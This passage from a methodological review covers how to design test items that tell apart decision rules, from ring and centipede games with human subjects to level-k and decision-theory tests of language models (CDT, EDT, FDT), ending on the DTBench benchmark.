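Five discriminating items are plenty if the chooser rarely makes errors, but far too few if it makes them often. With more than two rules, the hardest pair to tell apart is the one with the smallest distance, meaning the fewest items on which the two rules disagree. A good item set makes that smallest distance as large as possible. Four more problems like A would raise the distance between Rules I and II from 1 to 5, but Rules II and IV would stay at distance 2. Statistical models that estimate the error rate can use the answers more efficiently than a simple count, but they cannot increase the distance between rules.

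The table assumes independent errors, so a model's fifteen answers to problem A do not count as fifteen discriminating items. Fifteen different problems of the same type come much closer to meeting that assumption.

### Ring games

Economists face the same design problem when they want to know how many steps people take in reasoning about one another. *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (Kneeland, 2015) used games in which four players form a ring and each chooses one of three actions. Each player's payoff depends on their own action and the next player's, with player 4's depending on player 1's. However, one of player 4's actions is best whatever player 1 does.

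A subject with first-order rationality will choose that best action when placed in position 4. A subject with second-order rationality also believes that others are rational, so in position 3 she expects player 4 to choose his best action and chooses her best response to it. The same reasoning requires third-order rationality in position 2 and fourth-order rationality in position 1.

Each subject plays every position in two rings that differ only in player 4's payoffs. This difference changes player 4's best action, which in turn changes every other player's equilibrium action. A subject who reasons only one step ahead has no reason to act differently in the two rings except in position 4.

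| Order of rationality | Position 4 | Position 3 | Position 2 | Position 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Equilibrium | Same in both rings | Same in both rings | Same in both rings |
| Second | Equilibrium | Equilibrium | Same in both rings | Same in both rings |
| Third | Equilibrium | Equilibrium | Equilibrium | Same in both rings |
| Fourth | Equilibrium | Equilibrium | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |

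Kneeland found that 93% of subjects were at least first-order rational, 71% at least second-order, 44% at least third-order and 22% at least fourth-order. The design is attractive because it assumes only that subjects ignore payoff changes too many steps away from them, and nothing about what an unsophisticated player does.

That assumption has not held up well. *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control* (Chen, Fong and Lin, 2023) cites an experiment by Lim and Xiong in which more than three quarters of subjects changed their actions between two identical rings. The choices predicted for different orders of rationality are also close together. If the equilibrium actions in position 3 are *c* in one ring and *b* in the other, a first-order subject might choose *c* in both, and a single mistake would then make her look second-order.

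The original games also could not exclude the rule of choosing the row of the payoff table with the largest sum. Jin (2016), in *Essays on Behavioral and Experimental Game Theory*, noticed that in one of Kneeland's two rings this row was also the equilibrium action for players 1, 2 and 3, so someone who followed the rule would look sophisticated. In position 1, 82.5% of Kneeland's subjects chose the equilibrium action in that ring, compared with 41.3% in the other.

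Jin ran new games with 192 students to separate the two rules. When the equilibrium row never had the largest sum, the distribution of types was close to Kneeland's, with over 40% at the third order or above. When some equilibrium rows had the smallest sums and contained zeros, the share at the third order or above fell to 10%. Even with one deviation allowed, 16.8% of subjects in the first set of games and 35.4% in the second fitted no type, compared with a single subject in Kneeland's main data. Comparing two rings seems to protect the classification when subjects are mildly drawn to large numbers, but not when they are strongly put off the equilibrium row.

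A player's beliefs about the other player also complicate the prediction matrix, as they did in the ultimatum game. Suppose two players each try to guess half of the other's number. A player who reasons to equilibrium guesses 1, but so does one who expects the other to guess 2 and takes a single step of reasoning. To hold these beliefs constant, Chen and colleagues had students play against computers and told them that the computers were rational and expected others to be rational too. Students reached higher levels of reasoning against the computers than against the recorded choices of other students. About 38% kept the same level across ring games and guessing games, 6 percentage points more than chance would produce. That is only modestly better than chance, but without such control, Cerigioni and coauthors had found a correlation of only 0.10 between people's levels in ring games and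 in a similar guessing game. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) warn that the game itself may affect the level a researcher identifies so much that it invalidates the result.

### Centipede games

In a centipede game, two players alternate turns, and on each turn the player chooses either to "take", which ends the game, or to "pass". Each player would rather take at her next turn than now, but would rather take now than have the other player take in between. A selfish player who reasons backward from the end, and expects the same of her opponent, takes at once. In a well-known early experiment, only 37 of 662 games ended on the first move.

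People might pass because they are altruistic, because they make mistakes, or because they expect the other player to pass. We can't tell which from choices in the usual games. In the standard version, where the total payoff grows steeply, a first player would always pass whether she wanted to maximize the total payoff, was a naive optimist, or was a selfish level-1 player who expected her opponent to choose at random. In the other common version, where the total stays constant, most of the theories predict stopping early.

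In *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games*, Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola (2016) designed 16 games to make the theories' predictions differ. The total payoff rises in some games, falls or stays constant in others, and both rises and falls in four. They had the 151 subjects choose in advance when to stop, because a player who stopped at her first turn would otherwise never reveal the rest of her plan.

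For each pair of theories, the researchers calculated how often the predictions differed. The hardest pair to separate in earlier work had been level-k reasoning and *quantal response equilibrium*, in which players make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lose them more, and expect others to do the same. In the new games, the most likely choice under quantal response differed from the level-k prediction in 52% to 66% of decisions, or about eight to eleven games per subject, depending on the level.

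Equilibrium seemed to predict choices much better in some games than in others. In the standard game, 4% of first players stopped immediately, compared with 64% in one game with a falling total payoff. A researcher who ran only the second game might have concluded that people follow the equilibrium, but maximizing the total payoff and several levels of level-k reasoning predict the same choice there. Across all 16 games, the main estimates assign 63% of subjects to level-k reasoning, 27% to quantal response, 8% to equilibrium and 3% to naive optimism.

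The study found almost no one who maximized the total payoff, a rule whose predictions differ from equilibrium in 88% of decisions. But when the researchers let the strength of altruism vary, they estimated that altruistic players value the other player's money at 22% of their own. Such players differ from equilibrium players in only 6 of 32 decisions, usually because they are indifferent between the equilibrium choice and another. These games can therefore rule out strong altruism, but weak altruism is nearly indistinguishable from selfishness. When a rule has an adjustable parameter, some values may make its predictions nearly the same as a rival's, so a researcher needs to check how often the two rules' predictions differ at the estimated value.

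### One action for each depth of reasoning

Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, apply this approach to measure how many steps of level-k reasoning a language model can carry out. Let *a*⁽⁰⁾ be the choice of a level-0 player, who does not reason about others, and let *a*⁽ᵏ⁾ be the best response to *a*⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾. They require that no two levels up to some maximum *K* share an action, so *a*⁽ʲ⁾ ≠ *a*⁽ᵏ⁾ whenever 0 ≤ *j* < *k* ≤ *K*. A single game must therefore put every pair of these levels at distance 1.

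An earlier test of language models used a division game that fails this condition. In a simplified version, two players each claim part of a pool of 10 coins and get nothing if their claims add up to more than 10. If a level-0 player, who does not reason at all, claims 7, a level-1 player's best response is to claim the other 3. A level-2 player's best response to 3 is to claim 7, which is the same choice the level-0 player made.

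Their new game, Ring 11–20, has five players in a ring, each of whom chooses a whole number from 1 to 20. A player receives that number, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 less than her left neighbor's, plus 3 if it is exactly 7 more than her right neighbor's. A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and picks 20. If both neighbors pick 20, the best choice is 17, which gives 27. The next best responses are 14 and 11. Against 11, the best response is 18, which gives 21 with the smaller bonus, compared with 18 for choosing 8 and 20 for choosing 20. The full sequence is 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13, and then it returns to 20. The game therefore distinguishes levels 0 to 9.

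The jumps in Ring 11–20 help expose a model that extrapolates instead of working through each level. Zhang and Sarkar also adapted three existing games: a number-request game, a bargaining game, and an all-pay auction, in which losers pay their bids too. In these games the sequence changes by a constant amount, at least up to level 9, so a model could work out the first step and extrapolate. In Ring 11–20, a model that kept subtracting 3 would answer 8 at level 4 instead of 18, and 8 matches no level.

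The researchers tested four models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro, against opponents at levels 0 to 9, with 20 trials for each combination. The correct answer was always one level above the opponent. In the *recursive* condition, the prompt described how the opponent reasons. In the *inductive* condition, the model could instead look up 30 of the opponent's past choices, which the researchers had generated with random noise. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the recursive condition, then in the inductive condition at the lowest of three noise levels.

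| Model | Number request | All-pay auction | Bargaining | Ring 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 64.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 71.1 / 65.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 |

In the recursive condition, three of the models did well, including in Ring 11–20, where constant-step extrapolation fails. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about half as high, but was within one level of the right answer in 91% to 100% of trials. It computed the individual best responses correctly but stopped one step short. The error began above level 4, where the prompts also changed from describing the opponent's thinking in sentences to naming its level. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design cannot separate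 the effects of wording and depth. A model that took "your opponent is Level 5" as an instruction to play *as* a level-5 player would make the same mistake, so the result may not reflect a limit on reasoning.

Zhang and Sarkar also compared the models' written reasoning with their actions. Claude Opus 4.8 read the reasoning without seeing the final answer and extracted the choice that each model expected its opponent to make. In the recursive condition, the depth implied by that expectation matched the depth of the action almost everywhere. They call this an upper estimate because they could compare only trials in which the expectation and the action each corresponded to exactly one level, which excluded many trials where the model was confused.

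They interpret the inductive results as a sharp loss of accuracy when models have to infer an opponent's level from its play, but much of the loss may come from the scoring. Only the best response to the opponent's *most common* choice counts as correct, although the histories include other choices that a sensible player would take into account. The paper's formula for generating the histories can be used to calculate what such a player would do. In the all-pay auction, a level-1 opponent bids 1 about 67% of the time and 2 about 22%. The answer scored as correct, a bid of 2, has an expected payoff of 7.4, while a bid of 3 has an expected payoff of 8.1. In the bargaining game, the answer scored as correct against a level-1 opponent is to demand 18, which yields 5.9 on average, while demanding 15 yields 10.5.

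The pattern of errors fits this explanation. Counting answers one level off as correct raises the auction scores from 10–18% to 78–90% but barely changes the bargaining scores, as expected if good answers there are three levels off. At the deepest level of the number-request game, the models identified the opponent almost exactly but went back to the level-0 choice of 70 in 64 of 80 trials. By the same calculation, 70 is worth slightly more than the "correct" answer of 50. A low score in these games could therefore mean that a model failed to infer the opponent's level, or that it inferred the level and responded well to a noisy opponent. To separate these cases, a prediction matrix has to be calculated from exactly the information in the prompt, including the noise.

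### Choosing the most informative item

Counting distances treats all discriminating items alike. A more general approach asks how much the answer to an item should reduce a researcher's uncertainty about the rule. Let *p*(*r*) be the probability she currently gives to rule *r*, and P(*y* | *r*, *x*) the probability of answer *y* to item *x* under that rule. The *expected information gain* from asking *x* is

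I(*x*) = H(Y | *x*) − Σᵣ *p*(*r*) H(Y | *r*, *x*),

where H = −Σ P(*y*) log₂ P(*y*) measures in bits how unpredictable the answer is. The first term is the unpredictability of the answer when she doesn't know the rule, and the second is what would remain on average if she did.

With two equally probable rules and a 10% error rate, a question on which both rules recommend A will be answered A with probability 0.9, whichever rule the AI follows. The answer's entropy is 0.469 bits whether or not the rule is known, so the expected information gain is zero. If one rule recommends A and the other B, each answer has an overall probability of 0.5. The answer's entropy is then 1 bit if the rule is unknown and 0.469 bits if it is known, so the expected gain is 0.531 bits.

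El-Gamal and Palfrey brought this kind of calculation to experimental economics in *Economical Experiments* (1996). They start with a set of behavioral models and a family of possible games, run the game they expect to be most informative, and continue until only one model has reasonable odds. *Adaptive design optimization*, which Cavagnaro, Myung and colleagues proposed for cognitive science in 2010, recalculates the gain after each answer and uses it to choose the next item.

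The benefit appears with as few as three rules. The expected-payoff, worst-case and best-case rules each start with a probability of one third. If a model answers item 5 by choosing an even chance of $100 or nothing over $40 for sure, the probability of the worst-case rule drops to about 5%, and the other two rise to 47% each. Asking item 5 again would then provide only 0.12 bits of information, whereas asking item 3, on which the expected-payoff and best-case rules disagree, would provide 0.53.

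Language models suit this method because a researcher can put each item in a fresh conversation, where earlier answers cannot influence later ones. But the calculation finds the best items for separating the rules on the list, and these may be useless for discovering that the model follows some other rule. It also tends to favor a few items heavily, which is a problem if the model has unusual difficulty with one of them. Using randomly chosen items for part of the test protects against both problems and makes the test only slightly less efficient.

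### Famous games and unfamiliar ones

When an item comes from a textbook, giving the published answer is always another candidate rule. A model that defects in the standard prisoner's dilemma may be maximizing its payoff or recalling what it has read. Recall could also explain a model's choice in Newcomb's problem, which has two published answers. Researchers can give the recall rule its own row in the prediction matrix and change the payoffs to create items on which it disagrees with the other rules. If a researcher keeps the story of the prisoner's dilemma but changes the numbers so that cooperating always gives the higher payoff, a payoff maximizer will cooperate and a model relying on recall will defect.

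Two studies from 2026, both cited by Zhang and Sarkar, suggest that recall affects how models play. Georgousis and colleagues altered the payoffs of well-known games and found that models kept playing the familiar strategy after the equilibrium had changed. Nie and colleagues replaced named games with randomly generated payoff tables, and performance fell dramatically. The first result is stronger evidence of recall because the recall rule predicts the particular wrong answer the models gave. The second could also mean that random tables are harder to work through.

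A wrong answer to any unfamiliar item may also come from either a different decision rule or a failure to understand the question. Experimenters routinely check human subjects' understanding. Jin gave subjects a short quiz and four unpaid practice games, and Iriberri and colleagues required subjects to answer control questions before starting. With a language model, a researcher can ask it in a separate conversation to calculate the payoffs for several combinations of choices, and can add items to the test on which every candidate rule recommends the same option. The checks should not reveal the reasoning the test is meant to measure. Chen and colleagues, for instance, told their subjects that the computers were rational but not which strategy they would use.

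A model that passes such a check may still not apply what the check tested. In the ring where Jin gave the equilibrium rows the lowest sums, 99% of subjects found the best action in position 4, so nearly all could read the payoff tables. Only 45% chose the equilibrium action in position 3, which takes one more step of reasoning.

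## Questions that separate causal, evidential and updateless decision theory

If an AI takes one box in Newcomb's problem, that is evidence against its following CDT, but EDT, FDT and UDT all recommend the same choice. Other problems from the philosophical literature can be used to distinguish these theories. Seven problems, including Newcomb's, fall into three groups according to which theory's recommendation differs from the rest. FDT and UDT recommend the same choice in all seven, so they can share a row of the prediction matrix.

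### Where CDT stands alone

In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each cooperates or defects. The agent knows that her twin reasons exactly as she does. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing.

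CDT recommends defecting, because her choice has no effect on her twin's and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. Under EDT, cooperating is evidence that the twin cooperates too, so it is worth $1,000,000, compared with $1,000 for defecting. FDT gives the same figures because one procedure produces both choices. The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice replacing the prediction, and the philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that the two problems are equivalent.

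### Where EDT stands alone

The smoking lesion problem is set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, which 1% of other people get. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding the cancer at $1,000,000.

CDT recommends smoking, since it gains $1,000 and changes nothing else. So does FDT, because the lesion neither runs nor predicts her decision procedure. But plain EDT recommends refraining, because it treats smoking as evidence of the lesion. If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, refraining is worth $990,000 and smoking $11,000, the same figures as in Newcomb's problem. Sjölander describes this as ordinary confounding, in which a common cause makes two things correlate.

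Soares and Fallenstein introduced XOR blackmail in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), where they called it "evidential blackmail". In the later version by Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor knows whether the rumor is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will refuse. She receives the letter, which explains all this.

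Given that the letter has come, paying means there are no termites and refusing means there are. EDT therefore recommends paying, which means losing $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. CDT recommends refusing, because a payment can't remove termites. FDT compares her expected loss under each output of her decision procedure. Let *t* be the probability of termites. If she is someone who pays, the letter comes whenever there are no termites, and her expected loss is *t* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *t*) × $1,000. If she is someone who refuses, her expected loss is only *t* × $1,000,000, so FDT also recommends refusing.

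In the original story, an AI that trades stocks faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal costing $150 million, and the blackmailer demands $100 million. On average, an AI that pays loses $100.2 million, and one that refuses loses $0.6 million.

### Where FDT and UDT stand alone

In Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy will rescue her only if she is going to pay $1,000 once they reach the city. Being left behind would cost her the equivalent of $1,000,000. Once she is in the city, CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money, because she is already safe. FDT recommends paying, because an agent who pays loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, while one who refuses loses $990,000.

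In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box if it predicted that she would take only that box upon seeing it full. She sees that it is full. CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes, because that pays $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. FDT recommends taking only the second, because agents who do so average about $990,000 and agents who take both average $11,000.

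MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that, without the words in italics, an agent could decide to take one box only if the million is missing. The prediction would then always be wrong, which contradicts the premise that the predictor is accurate.

Counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009, involves a fair coin. On heads, a reliable predictor gives the agent $10,000 if it predicted that she would pay $100 on tails. On tails, it asks her for the $100. The coin has landed tails. CDT and EDT recommend refusing, since paying can no longer gain her anything. UDT recommends paying, because before the toss a policy of paying had an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950.

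*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an equivalent card game. Alice draws a high or low card, may reveal it, and wants to keep a high card secret. If she always reveals a low card because doing so seems harmless, then hiding her card gives away that it is high. An agent following UDT hides the card either way. The paper adds that UDT makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every situation that may arise.

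Here is the whole matrix. A question mark means that some philosophers derive the opposite choice from the same theory.

| | Newcomb | Copy | Smoking lesion | Hitchhiker | Transparent Newcomb | XOR blackmail | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two boxes? | Defect | Smoke | Refuse | Two boxes | Refuse | Refuse |
| EDT | One box? | Cooperate? | Refrain? | Refuse | Two boxes | Pay | Refuse |
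| FDT and UDT | One box | Cooperate | Smoke | Pay | One box | Refuse | Pay |

These recommendations depend on when in the scenario the agent chooses. If she could bind herself to pay while still in the desert, CDT and EDT would also recommend it, so a question about what she should commit to cannot separate the theories.

### Which predictor the question describes

CDT has a question mark for Newcomb's problem because Neal argues that it recommends taking one box if the predictor simulates the chooser. A researcher could rule out simulation by saying that the predictor uses statistical patterns in facts such as age, school grades and place of birth, but that wording may change what FDT recommends.

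Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish correlations that arise because two things compute the same function from merely statistical ones. Two working calculators must give the same answer to a sum, but if both happen to be pink, painting one green would not change the other's color. An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) takes only the first kind of correlation into account. A predictor in Newcomb's problem who relies on the agent's birthplace is more like the lesion in the smoking lesion problem than like a twin who reasons the same way, so on this account an FDT agent would take both boxes.

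It would be better to say that the predictor has studied how the agent reasons, without simulating her, and is right 90% of the time. Neal argues that only simulation could make predictions nearly perfect, so a claim of 99.9% accuracy might reintroduce the possibility of simulation. Lowering the figure to 90% doesn't change EDT's choice, because 90% is still far above the accuracy at which EDT switches to one box.

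### The tickle defence

The most important dispute is over what EDT recommends in the smoking lesion problem. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that the lesion can influence an agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires. If she notices an urge to smoke (the "tickle"), she already has whatever evidence her choice could give her about the lesion.

For example, suppose that 90% of people with the urge have the lesion, and that among people with the urge, smokers are no more likely to have it than abstainers. An agent who feels the urge has an 89.2% chance of cancer whether or not she smokes. Smoking is no longer evidence that she will get cancer, so EDT recommends it for the extra $1,000, as CDT does.

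An agent does not always feel an urge, so Eells also appealed to a "metatickle", the agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, which lets her anticipate her choice. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) explains that this argument also leads an agent following EDT to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. A defender of EDT might not want that result. The prisoner's dilemma against a copy has the same structure, so she would defect there too.

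According to *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), the defence fails if the agent cannot introspect well enough or if it regards itself as one of a class of agents that make decisions in a similar way. Either could be true of a language model. A prompt about a smoker also has to specify whether she feels an urge, because the model has no urge of its own to observe.

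Yudkowsky and Soares reject EDT but think the smoking lesion problem is unfair to it. If everyone in the population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking could not correlate with the lesion. They recommend that philosophers abandon the problem. XOR blackmail supports the same objection to EDT without this weakness, because even an EDT agent with perfect self-knowledge would pay.

The dispute affects how to interpret a chooser that takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking problem. The informal test *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder* reports this pattern in language models. The pattern fits FDT, but it also fits an EDT chooser that imagines an urge in the smoking problem and finds nothing comparable in Newcomb's.

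### How many problems a test needs

Newcomb's problem and the hitchhiker together distinguish the three theories. CDT takes both boxes and refuses to pay, EDT takes one box and refuses to pay, and FDT takes one box and pays. But EDT differs from each of the others on only one problem, so a single mistake by an AI that follows EDT can make its answers match CDT's or FDT's exactly.

If the researcher adds XOR blackmail, every pair of theories differs on two of the three problems. One mistake then produces a record that fits none of the theories, so she can tell that something went wrong but not which theory the chooser was following. Suppose it takes one box, refuses to pay the driver and refuses to pay the blackmailer. Changing the first answer gives CDT's record, changing the second gives FDT's, and changing the third gives EDT's.

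To identify the theory despite one mistaken answer, every pair of theories must differ on at least three problems. Adding counterfactual mugging and the prisoner's dilemma against a copy achieves this without the smoking lesion. CDT and EDT then differ on three of the five problems, as do EDT and FDT, while CDT and FDT differ on four.

This assumes that the candidate set is complete. MacDermott and colleagues classify theories along two dimensions. The first is whether a theory relies on evidence, physical causes, or what they call logical causes, which include two copies running the same code. The second is whether it is *updateful*, choosing an act in light of what the agent has observed, or *updateless*, choosing a policy without taking the observation into account. Ordinary CDT and EDT are updateful and FDT is updateless, which leaves three other combinations. The next table includes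 two of them and Eells's version of EDT. Some entries come from the paper, and the rest follow from the same definitions.

| | Newcomb | Copy | Hitchhiker | Counterfactual mugging | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two boxes | Defect | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| EDT | One box | Cooperate | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| FDT and UDT | One box | Cooperate | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| EDT with a metatickle | Two boxes | Defect | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
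| Updateful FDT | One box | Cooperate | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Updateless CDT | One box | Defect | Pay | Pay | Refuse |

The ambiguous record above is exactly what updateful FDT recommends, so the apparent mistake could come from an agent consistently following a theory that the researcher left out. Updateless CDT is also a reason to ask about both Newcomb's problem and the copy. The predictor examines the agent, so its prediction depends physically on her policy, but nothing about her physically affects her copy. With all six theories as candidates, some pairs differ on only one of the five problems, so the researcher again needs several versions of each problem.

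### Varying how closely the copy matches

The seven problems each give a yes-or-no answer. The dilemma against a copy can reveal more if the researcher varies the probability *q* that the copy makes the same choice as the agent. Let the agent get 2 points for defecting alone, 1 if both cooperate, 0 if both defect and −1 for cooperating alone. The expected points under EDT are:

- Cooperate: *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × (−1) = 2*q* − 1
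- Defect: *q* × 0 + (1 − *q*) × 2 = 2 − 2*q*

EDT recommends cooperating when 2*q* − 1 is greater than 2 − 2*q*, that is, when *q* exceeds 3/4. CDT treats the copy as cooperating with some fixed probability *p*, whatever the agent does. The expected value is then 2*p* − 1 for cooperating and 2*p* for defecting, so CDT recommends defecting at every value of *q*. Starting to cooperate as *q* passes 3/4 is therefore much better evidence of evidential reasoning than cooperating with a perfect copy.

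Altruism can also produce cooperation. Suppose a chooser following CDT gives each of the copy's points a weight *w* relative to its own. By cooperating, the chooser loses one point and gives the copy two, whatever the copy does. It will therefore cooperate at every *q* if 2*w* > 1, meaning that it cares more than half as much about the copy's points as about its own. A chooser with a habit of cooperating whenever a prompt mentions a copy will also cooperate at every *q*.

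The researcher can separate these explanations by changing the payoffs as well as *q*. In each game below, a chooser who cooperates loses a fixed amount and the copy gains a larger amount. The table shows the values of *q* at which each chooser cooperates.

| Cost and gift | Points* | CDT, selfish | EDT, selfish | CDT with *w* = 0.6 | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 1 to give 10 | 10, 9, 0, −1 | Never | Above 55% | Always | Always |
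| Pay 1 to give 2 | 2, 1, 0, −1 | Never | Above 75% | Always | Always |
| Pay 4 to give 5 | 5, 1, 0, −4 | Never | Above 90% | Never | Always |

*For defecting alone, both cooperating, both defecting and cooperating alone.

A selfish EDT chooser responds to both *q* and the payoffs, the altruist responds only to the payoffs, and the habitual cooperator responds to neither. Combinations of these are harder to identify. For example, an EDT chooser with *w* = 0.5 would switch at 50% instead of 75% in the middle game.

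A selfish EDT chooser would also switch at 50% if it made a different assumption about mismatches. With two options, a copy that doesn't match must do the opposite, but a "similarity score" of 70% doesn't specify what the other player does in a mismatch. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) found that language models usually assumed that a player who did not match them would defect. Defecting is then worth 0 and cooperating is still worth 2*q* − 1, so the threshold falls to 1/2. The game in which a cooperator gives up 4 points hardly helps to distinguish this assumption from altruism, because the threshold would be 80% under the assumption and 75% under altruism. It is easier to state in the prompt what the other player does in a mismatch.

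Telling a model only that it faces "a copy of itself" leaves even more unspecified. Two copies of a language model that sample their answers draw independently from the same distribution. If a model knew that it cooperates 60% of the time, its copy would cooperate with 60% probability whatever the model did in this round. Its choice would then give it no evidence about the copy's choice, and EDT would recommend defecting. If the model did not know how it tends to choose, its choice would be evidence about the copy's. Stating *q* avoids this problem.

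Some controls help detect the habit. At *q* = 50%, the copy's choice is independent of the chooser's, so selfish EDT and CDT agree. Kundu and colleagues also used prompts that didn't mention similarity, said that a score existed but was unavailable, or gave scores based on coin tosses and die rolls. Several models cooperated even when the score was missing or only noise, and the score's value as evidence can't explain that cooperation.

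To separate EDT from FDT, the researcher can vary the source of the match rather than *q*, because both theories have the same thresholds when the match comes from shared reasoning. In one version, the other player runs the same code. In another, it runs unrelated code but has happened to make the same choice in 95% of past games. Plain EDT treats the two versions alike, while FDT recommends cooperating only in the first.

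### Other reasons for the same answers

Paying the driver is ambiguous evidence for FDT, because people also pay to keep a promise or out of gratitude to someone who saved their life. Yudkowsky and Soares note that some philosophers would pay the driver yet take both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, although the two problems are equivalent. They suggest that the hitchhiker problem's "moral overtones" may explain the difference. A chooser who pays the driver but takes both transparent boxes is probably keeping a promise. It is harder to explain the choices of someone who takes only one transparent box and also pays after losing the coin toss that way, because neither problem involves a promise or a favor.

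Moral rules can mislead in the other direction, because a model that has learned never to give in to blackmail will refuse to pay in XOR blackmail whatever its decision theory. The researcher can avoid the word "blackmail" and describe the letter as an unusual request for payment from someone with a reputation for honesty.

Disbelief is more damaging, because it makes every theory give the same answers as CDT. An agent who thinks the predictor is guessing sees no link between the prediction and her choice or policy, so EDT and FDT also recommend taking both boxes and refusing to pay in every problem in the table. A researcher can check for disbelief by asking in a separate conversation how likely the opaque box is to be full if the chooser takes one box, and if it takes both. If the two answers are the same, taking both boxes is not evidence of which theory the model follows.

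A question that names a theory can test a model's knowledge ("What would EDT recommend here?") or ask for its opinion ("Do you agree more with EDT or CDT?"), which the model may not act on. DTBench, a set of questions about decision theory problems from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, separates knowledge from attitudes. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, it has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about attitudes, such as whether a model recommends taking one box. To identify a decision rule, a researcher should ask what the model does in the situation without naming the theory or the problem, since either name can prompt the model to recall what it has read.

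### Whether FDT and updateless EDT come apart

Updateless EDT is the third combination in MacDermott and colleagues' classification. It ignores what the agent has observed and chooses the policy *π* with the highest E(U | *π*), the expected utility given that the agent has that policy. FDT chooses the policy with the highest E(U | do(*π*)), the expected utility if an intervention set the policy to *π* everywhere that anyone runs or predicts it.

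Updateless EDT and FDT recommend the same choice in six of the seven problems. In XOR blackmail, for example, updateless EDT does not take the letter's arrival as given, so it yields the same expected losses as FDT and recommends refusing to pay. The two might differ only in the smoking lesion problem, if the lesion correlates with the agent's whole policy.

MacDermott and colleagues doubt that the difference between updateless EDT and FDT matters. They say that the two seem to diverge only on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion, and that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. Updateless EDT is also easier to apply, since it requires only correlations. Applying FDT requires knowing what would change if a procedure had a different output, and nobody can yet say how to learn this from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares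 agree that this may be the largest open problem for their theory.

The argument that updateless EDT and FDT really differ is that conditioning counts correlations even when they reflect no causal or logical dependence on the decision. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would have done, and she then needs a $1,000 medical check. If she is almost certain that she will take the $1, taking the $100 is evidence that a ray has hit her. EDT therefore recommends taking the $1, which confirms her belief about herself. The example concerns a single act, and an agent who evaluates policies would avoid this problem if rays changed only acts. If rays could also change policies, updateless EDT would have the same problem and FDT would not.

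Researchers also disagree about how to interpret UDT. Wei Dai meant it to be evidential, but MacDermott and colleagues note that it seems to differ from updateless EDT on problems like the smoking lesion, and they prefer to group it with FDT. They add that the lack of formal definitions makes UDT and FDT hard to compare.

The disagreement depends on whether anyone can describe a coherent case in which something influences an agent's whole policy, the agent cannot detect the influence by introspection, and the correlation persists among agents who reason as she does. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves object that the correlation in the smoking lesion problem would vanish in a population of EDT agents, which suggests that such cases are hard to construct. Until someone produces one, an agent that takes one box, pays the driver and refuses the blackmailer could be following FDT, UDT or updateless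 EDT.

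## What decision-theory tests of language models have found

The largest test of language models' decision theory consists mostly of questions on which EDT, FDT and UDT agree. It can show whether a model's answers match CDT, and more capable models' answers match it less often. The questions can rarely distinguish EDT from FDT, so this result is weak evidence for the trend toward EDT that many people have described. A separate experiment tests more directly whether models reason evidentially, by having them play against players said to resemble them. Its results are mixed.

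### What DTBench measures

DTBench has 407 multiple-choice capability questions, which test knowledge of decision theories, and 130 questions about attitudes. Epoch AI reports that the vast majority are original and that the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote them, so a model can seldom recall a published answer. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that a second expert, Emery Cooper, checked every question, and that Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of the capability questions right, where random guessing would score 40%. Misunderstanding the theories therefore can't explain much of what the best models choose.

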